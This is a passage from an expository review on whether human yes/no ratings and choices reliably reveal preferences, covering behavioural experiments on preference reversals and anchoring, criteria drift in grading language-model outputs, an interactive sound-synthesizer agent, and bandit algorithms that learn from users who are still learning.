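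Slovic's main evidence is that people's preferences can reverse when the question changes. In 1973, he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran an experiment in a Las Vegas casino. People chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. In a typical pair, one bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But of those who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one.

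The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that this was an artefact. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed experiments to address them, but the reversals remained. Later work by Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced about 90% of reversals to the difference between choosing and pricing. Mostly, people asked too much for the bet with the big prize. A price is an amount of money, so naming one seems to draw attention to the amount a bet could pay.

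Yes/no ratings and pairwise comparisons are also two ways of asking about the same thing, so they might disagree in a similar way. A user who hears two sounds side by side may notice mainly that one is louder, but if she hears only one, she may ask herself whether it fits the scene. If the two methods produce different rankings, it isn't obvious which one an agent should learn.

An arbitrary first answer can also affect later ones. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), played 132 people a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones. They asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everybody then named the smallest payment they would accept for screams of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each. People first asked about 10 cents wanted about 40 cents on average, and those first asked about 50 cents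 wanted about 60.

Both groups were otherwise sensible, wanting more money for longer screams in about the same proportions. An observer who saw only one person's prices would think they came from a settled dislike of noise. The gap between the groups showed no sign of closing over the nine trials, although everyone knew exactly what the scream was like. The researchers had chosen annoying sounds partly because earlier work found that repeated exposure hardly changes how sensitive people are to them, so a change of taste over time is an unlikely explanation.

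In another experiment, 44 students heard three different unpleasant sounds. Before pricing each one, they said whether they would hear it again for a given sum. For half of them the sums were 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and for the other half the order was reversed. By the last sound, everybody had seen the same three sums. Students who had started with 10 cents and just seen 90 wanted 45 cents on average for that sound, while those who had started with 90 and just seen 10 wanted 63. The first question had more influence than the latest, even though it had been about a different sound.

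Other researchers have found weaker effects. In 2012, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found only very weak effects of arbitrary prices on people's valuations of ordinary goods and lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the experiment with annoying sounds and found a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. The original effect sizes are therefore probably too high. The finding that the first question outweighs the latest also comes from a small group of students.

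Only part of these valuations was arbitrary. In the experiments by Ariely and colleagues, more than 95% of people valued a cordless keyboard more than a cordless trackball, although the last two digits of their social security number strongly affected how much they would pay for either. When another group ranked the scream among everyday annoyances, such as missing a bus or spilling ice cream, an arbitrary starting price had no detectable effect on the ranking. So people seemed to know roughly what they liked more, but not how to put a price on it.

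A yes/no rating requires a similar conversion, from how much a user likes a sound to whether she likes it enough to say yes. If the experiments are a guide, the order in which she would rank two sounds may be fairly stable, while the point at which she starts to say yes depends on the first few sounds she hears. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper by the same researchers, questions whether people can always tell if a familiar experience is pleasant or unpleasant, which would make even the choice between yes and no partly arbitrary.

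### Whether practice settles a preference

Plott drew a different conclusion from the same kind of evidence. In his discovered preference hypothesis, people do have stable preferences, but their answers in an unfamiliar setting are impulsive. They need practice, feedback and a reason to care before their choices reflect what they want. On this view, early ratings are inaccurate measures of a preference the user already has, and the remedy is to let the user practise.

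Some results support him. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eliminated preference reversals by having people trade in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But people who lose money whenever they contradict themselves have a good reason to become consistent, whether or not they learn anything about what they like. Ariely and colleagues note that somebody who remembers their earlier choices and sticks to them will also look exactly like somebody with a stable preference.

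A better test is whether people who start from different points end up in the same place. Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight people bid for the chance to be paid for listening to the scream. Each group had first been asked about either 10 cents or a dollar. Within seven of the eight groups, the bids moved closer together over nine rounds, but the groups that had started with a dollar didn't move towards those that had started with 10 cents. Over the whole experiment, bids for a 60-second scream averaged $2.11 in the dollar groups and 67 cents in the 10-cent groups.

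This is evidence against Plott, but it isn't decisive, because nine rounds in 25 minutes is little practice and people have little reason to learn how to price a scream well. A sound designer has more to discover, because she works on problems she cares about and hears at once whether a sound suits the film. She may also have years of practice with similar sounds, though not with the one the agent has just made.

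People's ratings vary even when they judge familiar things. In *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009), people rated the same films three times on a five-star scale. The typical difference (root-mean-square) between two ratings of the same film by the same person was between 0.56 and 0.82 stars, depending on which rounds were compared. A difference of that size is enough to turn a lukewarm yes into a no. Films don't change between viewings and most people are well practised at judging them, so some of this variation is likely to remain however long a user practises.

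### Criteria that shift during grading

The closest studies to yes/no training look at people who build software on language models. These people often grade a sample of the model's outputs so that a program can learn to check the rest. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners do this with a tool called EvalGen. The model's task was to find up to three well-known people or things in a tweet and write a sentence about each. The practitioners gave outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and also chose written criteria, which EvalGen turned into automatic checks.

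Five of the nine people changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two people first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to accept an answer if most of its items were proper nouns. Under the new rule, some of their earlier thumbs-down ratings were wrong.

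Shankar and colleagues describe this as a catch-22, because people needed criteria to grade the outputs but had to grade outputs to find their criteria. They call the result criteria drift. One participant said it was hard to know what to do about hashtags "until you see it". Another twice gave a thumbs-down to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. A program therefore can't safely take consistency as a sign of a settled preference, because this person's later ratings matched the earlier ones but didn't show what they thought.

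The study was small, and the participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool. With more time, their criteria might have settled, as Plott would expect. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because people had adapted their criteria to what this particular model produced, so a new model could lead them to change their criteria again.

Later studies have found the same pattern. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, had 12 people with experience of automatic grading refine a language model's scores for texts such as essays and job applications. The participants discovered their criteria gradually from the outputs, and one wondered whether their list of criteria would ever be complete. Those without correct answers to compare against also found it hard to tell whether the scores were improving.

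Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for a model's answers before seeing any. The participants then read three answers to each question and revised their lists. The dietitians initially wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but after reading the answers they wrote an average of 4.2 each. The teachers' average number of criteria about visual layout rose from zero to 1.8.

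Some of these changes look like discovery. When an answer recommended a paleo diet, one dietitian added a rule against it, which she would presumably have agreed with an hour earlier if anyone had asked. Other changes look more like influence. Everyone had read the same three answers, and their criteria became more alike, often because they started to require things the answers already did. For example, an answer with bullet points led to a criterion requiring them. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is drift or overfitting, meaning that people fit their standards too closely to a few examples. The study can't distinguish the two because it had no group that spent the same time revising its criteria without seeing any answers, and none that saw different answers.

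If outputs influence what people want, whoever controls the outputs has some control over the ratings. In *Learning Recommendations While Influencing Interests*, Meshram, Manjunath and Karamchandani (2018) study this with a mathematical model of a system that recommends websites and learns from whether the user accepts. The system earns money for each visit and is penalized for making the user wait.

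In one of Meshram and colleagues' examples, with five websites, the user wants one particular topic in 90% of sessions. A specialist website covers it 70% of the time and pays the system 150 per visit. A general website covers it 25% of the time but pays 400. The system does best by recommending the general website 96% of the time. This calculation treats the user's interests as fixed, but they then let those interests respond to the recommendations. If a user becomes more interested in whatever she sees often, the system's income helps influence what she wants, and her later acceptances make the recommendations look better than they were. The model shows how this influence could work, but they didn't measure its strength in real users.

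### Four experts and a table of half a million sounds

The synthesizer agent is one of the few yes/no learners designed for people who don't yet know what they want. Scurto and colleagues built two versions and tried the first on four experts in a one-day pilot study, spending about two hours with each.

The experts first worked without an agent, turning 2, 6 or 12 unlabelled knobs to find a sound they liked. One consistently tested the knobs one at a time over their full range to learn what each did. Another consistently made big, haphazard moves and hoped for a lucky find, and the other two mixed these approaches. One participant described exploring as a state of mind in which you don't aim at anything precise. Somebody in that state may want to hear an ugly sound because it shows what a knob does, so her yes or no to it would be weak evidence of the sound she will want in the end.

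They then used the two buttons to guide an agent with 12 dials. Each dial had three positions, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, settings. The agent kept a table with an entry for every possible move from every setting, about 8.5 million in all. It made one move, waited for a yes or no, and updated the entry for that move with a standard algorithm called Sarsa:

q(s,a) ← q(s,a) + α[r + γq(s′,a′) − q(s,a)].

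Here q(s,a) is the table's value for move a in setting s, r is the rating, α is the step size, and s′ and a′ are the next setting and move. Because of the term γq(s′,a′), the value of a move includes predicted later ratings. That makes sense if the user has one goal and rates every move by whether it leads there. The instructions were based on a similar assumption, since participants were asked to say yes when a move brought them closer to a sound they enjoyed.

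Participants spent an average of 5.9 minutes with an agent. At one rating every 2.6 seconds, that is about 136 ratings for 8.5 million entries.

Each participant tried three agents. One always took the move with the highest value, another moved at random and ignored the ratings, and the third did each half of the time. Only one of the four participants noticed that the random agent was random, and the other three couldn't tell the agents apart. One participant said that "you convince yourself that the machine helps you" and then keep exploring with that in mind. Three of the four adapted their exploration to the agent's, so the participants and the agent influenced each other even when the agent had learned almost nothing.

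The three participants who rated every 2.6 seconds said yes 45% of the time. The fourth rated every 0.9 seconds and said yes 17% of the time. By the formula for information in a rating, the fourth could have supplied up to 0.74 bits per second, about twice as much as the others. But a person probably can't keep judging new sounds at that rate. People in the pilot also pressed buttons for reasons other than judging, so a fast series of noes may contain few opinions about sounds.

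### The Co-Explorer

The participants complained that the agent kept going in a direction after they had said no several times. They wanted to go back to earlier sounds, jump to new ones, and move the dials themselves. The second version, the Co-Explorer, used Deep TAMER's network instead of the table and gave them separate controls for all three.

The program has two kinds of yes/no rating. In a guiding rating, yes means "keep going that way" and no means "avoid going that way". The program applies it to the agent's last few moves, with the most weight on the latest. A zone rating labels the current region of the dials as interesting or not. The program applies this label to every move that leads there, so that the region attracts or repels the agent later. Having both ratings reduces the confusion seen in the pilot between "worse than before" and "bad in itself".

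Users can also give commands that the agent doesn't learn from. They can return to an earlier setting, jump to an unexplored one, or start and stop the agent, which makes ten moves a second while running. A user who just wants to hear something different can use these commands instead of pressing "no", so fewer false judgements should end up in the buffer.

While it runs by itself, the agent also seeks out unfamiliar settings. The program adds a bonus to the reward,

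β · √(1 / (V + C)),

where V is an estimate of how often the agent has visited similar settings. With the values that Scurto and colleagues used (β = 1 and C = 0.01), the bonus is 10 for a completely unfamiliar setting and about 1 after one visit. A yes is worth 1. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to play things the user hasn't heard, which helps her discover what she likes but can also make her ratings seem to have little effect.

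Twelve professionals tried the Co-Explorer in a three-hour workshop. In the first task, they had 25 minutes to explore a set of sounds and then picked five that represented its variety. They let the agent run by itself for about 13 of those minutes. Each person gave between 54 and 1,489 guiding ratings, of which 55% were positive on average. They gave fewer zone ratings, between 10 and 233 each, and 72% were positive. Two people found negative zones odd, and one of them worried that a no would permanently close off part of the space. Users who aren't sure what they want may hold back a no for that reason, which would make the ratings look more favourable than their opinions.

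People also meant different things by the same button. One participant said he was only looking for another direction and gave ratings "without any value judgement". Another hesitated to rate a promising direction because he wanted to hear where it went first. A third found it hard to judge sounds without context.

The second task gave participants a goal, which was to make two sounds for each of four pictures in 30 minutes. All of them found the agent easier to work with than before, and several said that the ratings made more sense now that they had something to aim for. They also had more practice by then, and the sounds were different, so the goal may not be the only reason. But the result fits the idea that some early ratings are vague because users have nothing to judge the sound against, rather than because they aren't paying attention.

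A user with four pictures has several goals at once, and a sound that is wrong for one may be right for another. The program's only way to handle this was a memory reset, which erased all stored ratings and started a new network. Three participants used it whenever they moved to pictures with a different atmosphere. Four never used it, including one who wanted to see how a single family of sounds could work for all four pictures. Resetting halfway through a session discards ratings that still hold along with those that have gone out of date.

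Response time was a problem again. Three participants wanted the agent to react to their ratings more quickly, and one of them said she couldn't feel that it was contributing at all. Five wanted the agent to move more slowly so that they could rate more precisely. When a sound had too much of something, another participant found it faster to turn the dial by hand than to wait for the agent to learn. These complaints are compatible, because a user can't judge individual moves at ten a second, and a network that has learned from many earlier ratings may not change much after one more.

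### Why the team gave up on one best policy

After the pilot, Scurto and colleagues concluded that aiming for one best policy might not make sense for someone who is exploring. Such a user may have several passing goals, make mistakes, treat the agent as a social partner, or deliberately try to make it do something surprising. There may be no single policy that fits all her ratings. The Co-Explorer therefore looks only one step ahead, and the team didn't try to train an agent she could reuse in another session.

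Because their users' preferences were still forming, Scurto and colleagues had nothing to measure the agent against. A researcher who trains an agent to play Bowling can plot its score against the number of ratings. But when a user's preference is still forming, a drop in approval may mean that the agent has got worse, that the user has become harder to please, or that she has changed her mind. Scurto and colleagues write that they knew of no way to evaluate this kind of learning quantitatively from a machine learning perspective.

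In a separate experiment, 14 people with varying experience of sound design switched back and forth between ordinary dials and guiding the Co-Explorer, then rated both on scales such as "dull" to "creative". The Co-Explorer scored significantly higher for novelty and stimulation, while the dials scored significantly higher for clarity and efficiency. The two didn't differ significantly in how enjoyable people found them. The team took this as proof that the Co-Explorer supports creativity better, but a questionnaire about how people felt can't establish that. The experiment also didn't include an agent that ignored the ratings, and in the pilot most people hadn't noticed when an agent ignored them. In another study, users could tell a learning agent from a random one, but they seemed to be noticing its overall way of exploring.

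### Two users who press the same buttons

Imagine two users who each hear the same ten bright sounds over a session and give the same answers: no, yes, no, no, yes, yes, no, yes, yes, yes. One has always liked bright sounds but carelessly presses the wrong button 40% of the time. The other pays full attention, but she was unsure about bright sounds at first and likes more of them as she hears what they can do, although she still says no to the seventh because of its harsh attack.

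The answers alone hardly distinguish the careless user from the careful one. The careless user has a constant 60% chance of saying yes. For the careful user, a program could fit a 40% chance for the first five sounds and an 80% chance for the last five. The sequence of answers is only about 2.4 times as likely with the rising chance as with the constant one, partly because the program had an extra number to adjust.

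Replaying the last five sounds a minute later, in a different order, would give the program much more information. The careful user should give the same five answers, while the careless one would have only about a 5% chance (0.6⁴ × 0.4) of doing so. At the pilot's pace, the test takes 13 seconds.

Playing the first five sounds again is of limited use for telling the careful user from the careless one. The careful user would now say yes to more of them, but so, on average, would the careless one, because he meant to say yes to all five the first time and said it to only two.

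The test can go wrong if the user recognises the sounds. Like the participant who gave thumbs-down ratings to stay consistent, she might repeat an answer she no longer agrees with. Mixing the repeats with new sounds would make this less likely. Asking her why she said no would also help. An answer like "too harsh" suggests a judgement, while the careless user might say he had meant to press yes.

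Repeating sounds can show that a user is paying attention, but not why her answers changed. She may answer steadily at the end of a session because she has discovered a fixed taste, settled on an arbitrary one, or come to like what the agent kept playing. If she went back to saying no after a night without the agent, that would be evidence against a fixed taste. To find out whether the early sounds had shaped her preference, researchers would have to know what she would have liked if the agent had started with different sounds. They can't run her session twice, but they could randomly assign many users different opening sounds, as Ariely and colleagues did with opening prices, and check whether the groups' answers still differ at the end.

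## Learning from a user who is also learning

A program can detect that its user's answers have changed by repeating a few sounds, but it still has to decide what to learn from those answers in the meantime. Several groups have studied that decision mathematically, with simulated users who learn how much they like each option by trying it. Their models build on the bandit problem, the simplest form of trial-and-error learning.

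### Slot machines and regret

In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among several options of unknown value. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, which pay a random amount at each pull. A player who sticks with the machine that has paid best so far may miss a better one, but trying the others loses money on the bad ones. For a user at the synthesizer, the options might be five kinds of sound, and the reward is how much she enjoys each example.

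The standard measure of performance, as *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) explains, is regret, which compares the player's rewards with those of the best option. If μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the averages of the options played in each round, the regret is

(μ* − μ₁) + (μ* − μ₂) + …

Suppose the best kind of sound is worth 0.8 on average and another is worth 0.5. Choosing the second kind for twenty rounds adds 20 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 6 to the regret. If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, the player isn't getting any better. If it grows like √T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Some researchers instead study how many rounds the player needs to identify the best option with a failure probability of at most δ.

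Many strategies keep a confidence interval for each option. A common choice is the option's average reward so far, plus or minus

√(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of times the player has tried option i, n is the total number of tries, and rewards have a standard deviation of about 1. After 100 tries in total, the margin is 0.6 for an option with 25 tries and 3.0 for an option with one. Because n keeps growing, the interval of a neglected option slowly widens, so the player eventually gives it another chance.

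In the ordinary problem, the player who makes the decisions also sees the rewards. When the user is learning too, only she knows how much she enjoyed a sound, so the program has to work from her responses.

### A user who accepts anything that might be good

*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a recommender system that observes only whether its user accepts or refuses each item. The user updates her estimate of how much she likes a kind of item only when she accepts one and tries it.

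She refuses an option only when another option's interval lies entirely above that option's own. Suppose that after 100 acceptances she has tried plucked tones 36 times, with an average of 1.0, and muffled tones 16 times, with an average of 0. Her interval for plucked tones runs from 0.5 to 1.5, and her interval for muffled tones runs from −0.8 to 0.8. These overlap, so she still accepts muffled tones. If muffled tones averaged −0.5, their interval would end at 0.3, below the interval for plucked tones, and she would refuse them.

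A user who is still learning may accept an option because it is good or because she hasn't tried it enough to rule it out. She refuses an option only when she has evidence against it. Refusals are also rare. They made up 1.2% of responses in one set of simulations, and at that rate a refusal carries about 6.4 bits of information, compared with 0.02 bits for an acceptance.

Early refusals can still be wrong, because one unlucky try can make a good option look bad. The algorithm therefore has two phases:

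1. Preparation: recommend one option until the user refuses it, then move on to the next. When she has refused every option once, start again. Rule nothing out, and stop after a set number of acceptances.
2. Elimination: always recommend the option with the fewest acceptances, and drop it the first time she refuses it. Stop when one option is left.

The length of the preparation depends on how often the user's intervals mislead her. After n acceptances, the chance that an option's true value lies above its interval is at most 1/n, and the same bound holds for lying below it. A wrong elimination requires a misleading interval for either the option she refuses or the one she prefers. Five options require four eliminations, which involve eight intervals that could mislead, so the failure probability is at most 8/n. Yao and colleagues set the number of acceptances with the slightly more cautious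 formula 2K/δ, where K is the number of options and δ is the allowed failure probability. For five options and a failure probability of 5%, the system needs 200 acceptances before it rules anything out, while an average session at the synthesizer has 235 ratings.

Lowering the failure probability δ from 5% to 1% raises the number of acceptances needed for preparation from 200 to 1,000, because that number grows like 1/δ. With visible rewards, the number of tries grows only like log(1/δ), so the same improvement would take about one and a half times as many. A system with access to rewards can also calculate its own intervals and be set to make them as cautious as needed, while one that receives only yes/no ratings depends on the user's intervals, which become safer only as she gains experience.

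### Why no algorithm can avoid the wait

Yao and colleagues prove that no other algorithm can do much better when δ is small. The proof uses two users whom the system may be unable to tell apart. Both like option 2 fairly well and strongly dislike options 3 to 5. The first user likes option 1 slightly more than option 2, while the second likes option 1 much less than option 2.

The first user usually enjoys option 1 and keeps accepting it, which distinguishes her from the second user. Occasionally, though, her first try is so disappointing that she then refuses the option, just as the second user does. After one try, her interval extends √(2 ln n) above that result, so she won't try again until n is large enough for the interval to reach as high as option 2's. The chance of a first try bad enough to keep her away for n acceptances is roughly 1/n, ignoring slowly changing factors.

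To bring that risk below δ, the system has to wait for about 1/δ acceptances. Recommending option 1 more often in the meantime doesn't help, since she refuses it and learns nothing. A system that could see her rewards and play options itself would try option 1 again, because a single bad result is weak evidence.

### What the preparation buys

In 1,000 simulated problems with five options and a 5% target, the algorithm needed 787 interactions on average and found the best option practically every time. At the pace of the synthesizer prototype's users, 787 responses would take 34 minutes. A leading bandit algorithm that treated each yes or no as an ordinary reward took 1,123 interactions and succeeded 97.8% of the time. Recommending all five options equally often for 787 rounds and then naming the one with the most acceptances succeeded only 60% of the time.

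Most of the preparation guards against rare bad luck. In a test with 20 options, a 1% target and users whose intervals were somewhat narrower than usual, the average was 29,895 interactions with the full preparation. When Yao and colleagues stopped the preparation after 20 acceptances, the average fell to 1,572 and the success rate fell only from 100% to 98.7%. A designer who can tolerate an occasional wrong answer should probably stop early too.

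The amount of preparation needed also depends on how readily the user explores. If she doubles the 2 ln n in her margin, the preparation for five options falls from 200 acceptances to 14, because she rarely rejects an option too soon. If she halves it, the preparation rises to 40,000 acceptances. But doubling it makes sessions longer overall, because she also takes longer to refuse options that really are worse. In the simulations, her sessions averaged 1,698 interactions instead of 787.

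Random slips are less of a problem. Yao and colleagues had users answer at random one time in ten, and changed the algorithm to drop an option only after about nine refusals. The algorithm then needed 959 interactions and succeeded 99.3% of the time.

### When a good item never gets tried

The accept-or-refuse model treats every option separately, so the user learns nothing about one kind of sound from trying another. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) lets her generalize. Each item has d features, such as brightness or length, and her average enjoyment of it is a weighted sum of those features. The weights are her true taste, which she doesn't know and estimates from the items she has tried. In each round the system shows her two items, she picks one, and she finds out how much she likes it only after picking it.

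In pairwise comparisons, passing over an item has the same effect as refusing it, because the user learns nothing about it. Suppose she would like bright sounds best, but the first one she tries is harsh. She now underestimates how much she likes brightness, so she picks the muffled sound from the next pair. That teaches her more about muffled sounds and nothing about bright ones, so she passes over the next bright sound too. A system that treats her choices as her true preferences will then show her fewer bright sounds.

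Yao and colleagues call this a vicious circle. Unlike random slips, these mistakes don't average out, because each one makes the next more likely.

A number g measures how slowly the user learns. After t rounds, her error about a kind of item she has tried n times is at most about t^g / √n. With g at 0, she learns at the usual statistical rate. A larger g allows for cruder estimates, or for curiosity and caution that sway her choices. If she tries everything about equally often, her error shrinks like t^(g − 1/2). The system's regret under Yao and colleagues' algorithm grows at most like

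d² · T^(1/2 + g),

apart from constants and logarithms. The table shows what different values of g mean, again without constants.

| g | User's error after 100 rounds | User's error after 10,000 rounds | Growth of regret bound over the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 × |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 25 × |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 63 × |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 100 × |

Once g reaches 1/2, the user's error may not shrink. Regret can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and the system isn't guaranteed to learn anything useful.

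### How to break the circle

The algorithm tracks a region containing every set of weights the user might have. If she prefers a bright sound to a dull one, the system can remove the part of the region where brightness has a negative weight. For a user who already knows her taste, a theorem guarantees that about 205 comparisons are enough to estimate the weights of five features to within 0.1, if the true weight vector has length 1. For ten features, the guarantee requires about 860 comparisons.

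For a learning user, the system adds a check before each cut:

1. Find two items whose comparison would cut the region roughly where it is widest.
2. Calculate how far the user's inexperience could shift her answer. If the possible shift is small compared with the region, show her the pair and make the cut, with a margin for error.
3. Otherwise, show her a pair that gives her experience of whatever she has tried least, and draw no conclusion from her choice.
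4. After a set number of rounds, show her only the item that the current estimate ranks highest.

The pair in step 3 breaks the circle because both items contain the unfamiliar feature. One sound might be much brighter than usual and the other much duller, so she learns about brightness whichever she picks. A user giving yes/no ratings could reject both. The method also relies on the weighted sum, which lets her infer from a dull sound how much she would like a bright one.

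In simulations, the algorithm had less regret than three established methods for learning from comparisons. One of these did reasonably well when users had plenty of experience with every feature, but much worse when they knew little about some features. Each result is an average of ten runs on a single problem, so the size of the advantage may vary on other problems.

A system can also encourage a user to try an item by offering an incentive, such as a discount in an online shop. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024) covers systems that do this while the user is still learning the value of each option.

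### Shrinking errors still cost a lot

Yao and colleagues proved only that regret must grow at least like √T, which left open whether a better algorithm could achieve lower regret when users learn slowly. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a user's errors can be as large as t^(g − 1/2) in round t, then for every algorithm there are problems on which its regret grows at least like T^(1/2 + g), even if it is given g. The bound for the earlier algorithm therefore has the best possible dependence on T.

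Cheng and colleagues found that, in the worst case, errors that fade over time are not much easier to handle than errors that a malicious user could make at any time. Their lower bound has the same order as earlier ones for malicious errors of the same total size. This worst case assumes that the errors hide exactly the differences the system needs to detect, and real beginners may make more helpful mistakes.

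Cheng and colleagues' own algorithm also handles tastes with a peak, such as a liking for a medium filter setting, which a weighted sum can't represent. It limits the effect of the user's errors by learning more slowly. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, its step size is 1/100 for a user with g at 0 and 1/1,000 for one with g at 0.25. The smaller step can slow learning unnecessarily if the user knows what she wants. They prove that, on some problems with no errors at all, it makes regret grow at least like T^0.75, when the larger step would keep it near √T. A designer who doesn't know how settled the user is can reduce the risk from errors only by accepting a greater risk of learning too slowly.

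### A helper that sees choices but not rewards

In Yao and colleagues' work, users choose which options to try. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), a helper, such as a household robot, makes that choice. In each round, the user suggests an option, the helper plays either that option or another, and the user sees the reward. The helper sees the user's suggestions but not the rewards.

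If the user knows her own values and makes only occasional mistakes, helping her is easy. The helper plays whatever she has suggested most often. It eventually stops making mistakes, so its total regret stays finite however long they continue.

The same rule can fail permanently when the user is still learning. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one gives 1 with a probability of 80% and nothing otherwise. The user tries the unfamiliar option first, and always suggests the option with the best average so far. In a fifth of cases, her first try gives nothing, so she switches to the safe option. If the helper settles ties in favour of the latest suggestion, it follows her, and neither of them plays the better option again, which loses them 0.3 per round on average.

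Chan and colleagues prove that a helper can avoid this if the user suggests the option with the best average so far more often than any other, which is a fairly weak condition. The helper tries every option occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise follows her most frequent suggestion. These trials correct her bad first impressions, and she identifies the best option as she gains experience, so the average regret per round falls to zero.

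### Why a better learner can be harder to help

The win-stay-lose-shift strategy repeats an option after a reward of 1 and switches to another at random after a reward of 0. A user who follows it without help never settles on one option, because even the best option sometimes gives a reward of 0. But she is ideal for a helper that plays for her, because she suggests the option it has just played exactly when the reward was 1. The helper can therefore work out every reward from her suggestions and play as well as if it had seen them all.

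A user with a more sophisticated learning strategy may reveal less through her choices. In Thompson sampling, she picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given what she has seen. This works well in the long run for a user acting alone, but a single suggestion from her may reflect a good result, a lack of experience or chance.

Chan and colleagues tested several strategies over 50 rounds on problems with four options, each paying 1 or 0. They trained a neural network as the helper for each strategy, and another for users who know their values but occasionally make mistakes. The table shows how much each helper changed the total reward.

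| User's strategy | Helper with the right model of the user | Helper that assumes she knows her values |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (a model of human choices) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to the best possible alone) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

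With the right helper, win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. Across twelve strategies, regret with a helper tended to be lower when the user's first five suggestions revealed more about the best option (a correlation of −0.82). The small loss with the Gittins index came from imperfect training, since a perfect helper could have followed the user's suggestions.

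The right-hand column shows that treating a learner as someone who already knows what she wants did harm with four of the five strategies. In a separate test, Chan and colleagues estimated the options' values from a user's first five choices. For three of the five strategies, an estimate that ignored her learning was worse than one made without watching her at all.

In another version, the helper had to decide in each round whether to play an option itself or let the user choose. With a learning user, the network learned to work in three stages. It first played every option so that she could learn about them, then let her choose and observed her choices, and finally played the option she seemed to like best. The helper for users who already know their values skipped the first stage. Yao and colleagues' preparation serves the same purpose, although they derived it from a different model.

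### What choices reveal after the user has settled

Exploration also makes a learning user informative. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) study an observer who watches someone learn and tries to estimate the value of each option. If the person already knew the best option, she would keep choosing it, and the observer would learn nothing about how close the others come. A person who is still learning returns more often to options that are nearly as good, which helps the observer estimate their values.

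A user who quickly finds her favourite option leaves the observer little evidence about the others. The observer's error for an option can't shrink faster than 1/√N, where N is the number of times the learner has tried it, and efficient learners try an inferior option only about log T times in T rounds. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 doubles log T, so the lower limit on the observer's error for that option falls by just 29%.

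Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, argue that choices reveal the learner's current beliefs, which may differ from the true values. Their method infers these beliefs from the probability of each choice. Suppose a user is choosing between two sounds, her uncertainty about each has a standard deviation of 0.5, and she picks the first with a probability of 70%. In one version of their model, she believes the first sound is better by 0.52. The believed difference is 2.33 if the probability is 99%, and 3.09 if it is 99.9%.

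When the probability is near certainty, a change of less than one percentage point therefore moves the estimate by 0.76, while the same change near 70% moves it by less than 0.03. An observer who has to estimate the probabilities from behaviour can't measure them that precisely, so Petriconi and colleagues use only rounds in which the learner is still exploring. This is awkward for a user whose preference is still forming, because her choices are most informative about how much she likes each option while her beliefs are least reliable.

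### Where the assumptions fail

All these users have a fixed true value for every option and only need to learn what it is. If a user instead forms her preferences as she goes, regret can't be measured, because there is no true value to compare against. Preparation might still make her answers consistent, but the system would then treat the preferences she settled on as ones she had all along.

Other bandit models let recommendations change the user. In *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits* (2023), each recommendation has a lasting effect on what the user responds to, as when misleading headlines make people click less later. *Influencing Bandits* (2024) warns that a system which exploits what it has learned may strengthen preferences that were initially weak. In the accept-or-refuse model, most of the 200 acceptances in preparation can come from recommending a single option, if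 the user never finds it clearly worse than another. A real listener would probably get bored and press no, and a system that assumed fixed tastes would wrongly treat that as dislike.

The models also depend on users who explore sensibly and keep track of results without bias. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulates a user who gives losses too much weight and misjudges probabilities. The helper was given the exact form of this bias and the class of reward each choice produced, but not what that reward was worth to the user. When the riskier option was better, the biased user earned 82.0 on average alone and 84.1 with the helper, a small gain that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.058). An unbiased learner earned 100.4.

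When the safer option was better, the biased user did slightly better alone than with the helper, because her caution suited the problem. Even a correct model of a user's bias may therefore help little over 300 rounds, and a designer will seldom have one. In Chan and colleagues' tests, a helper trained for the wrong learning strategy often did harm. The helper for users who mostly choose the option with the best average was the safest choice, since it helped every strategy in the table except the Gittins index.

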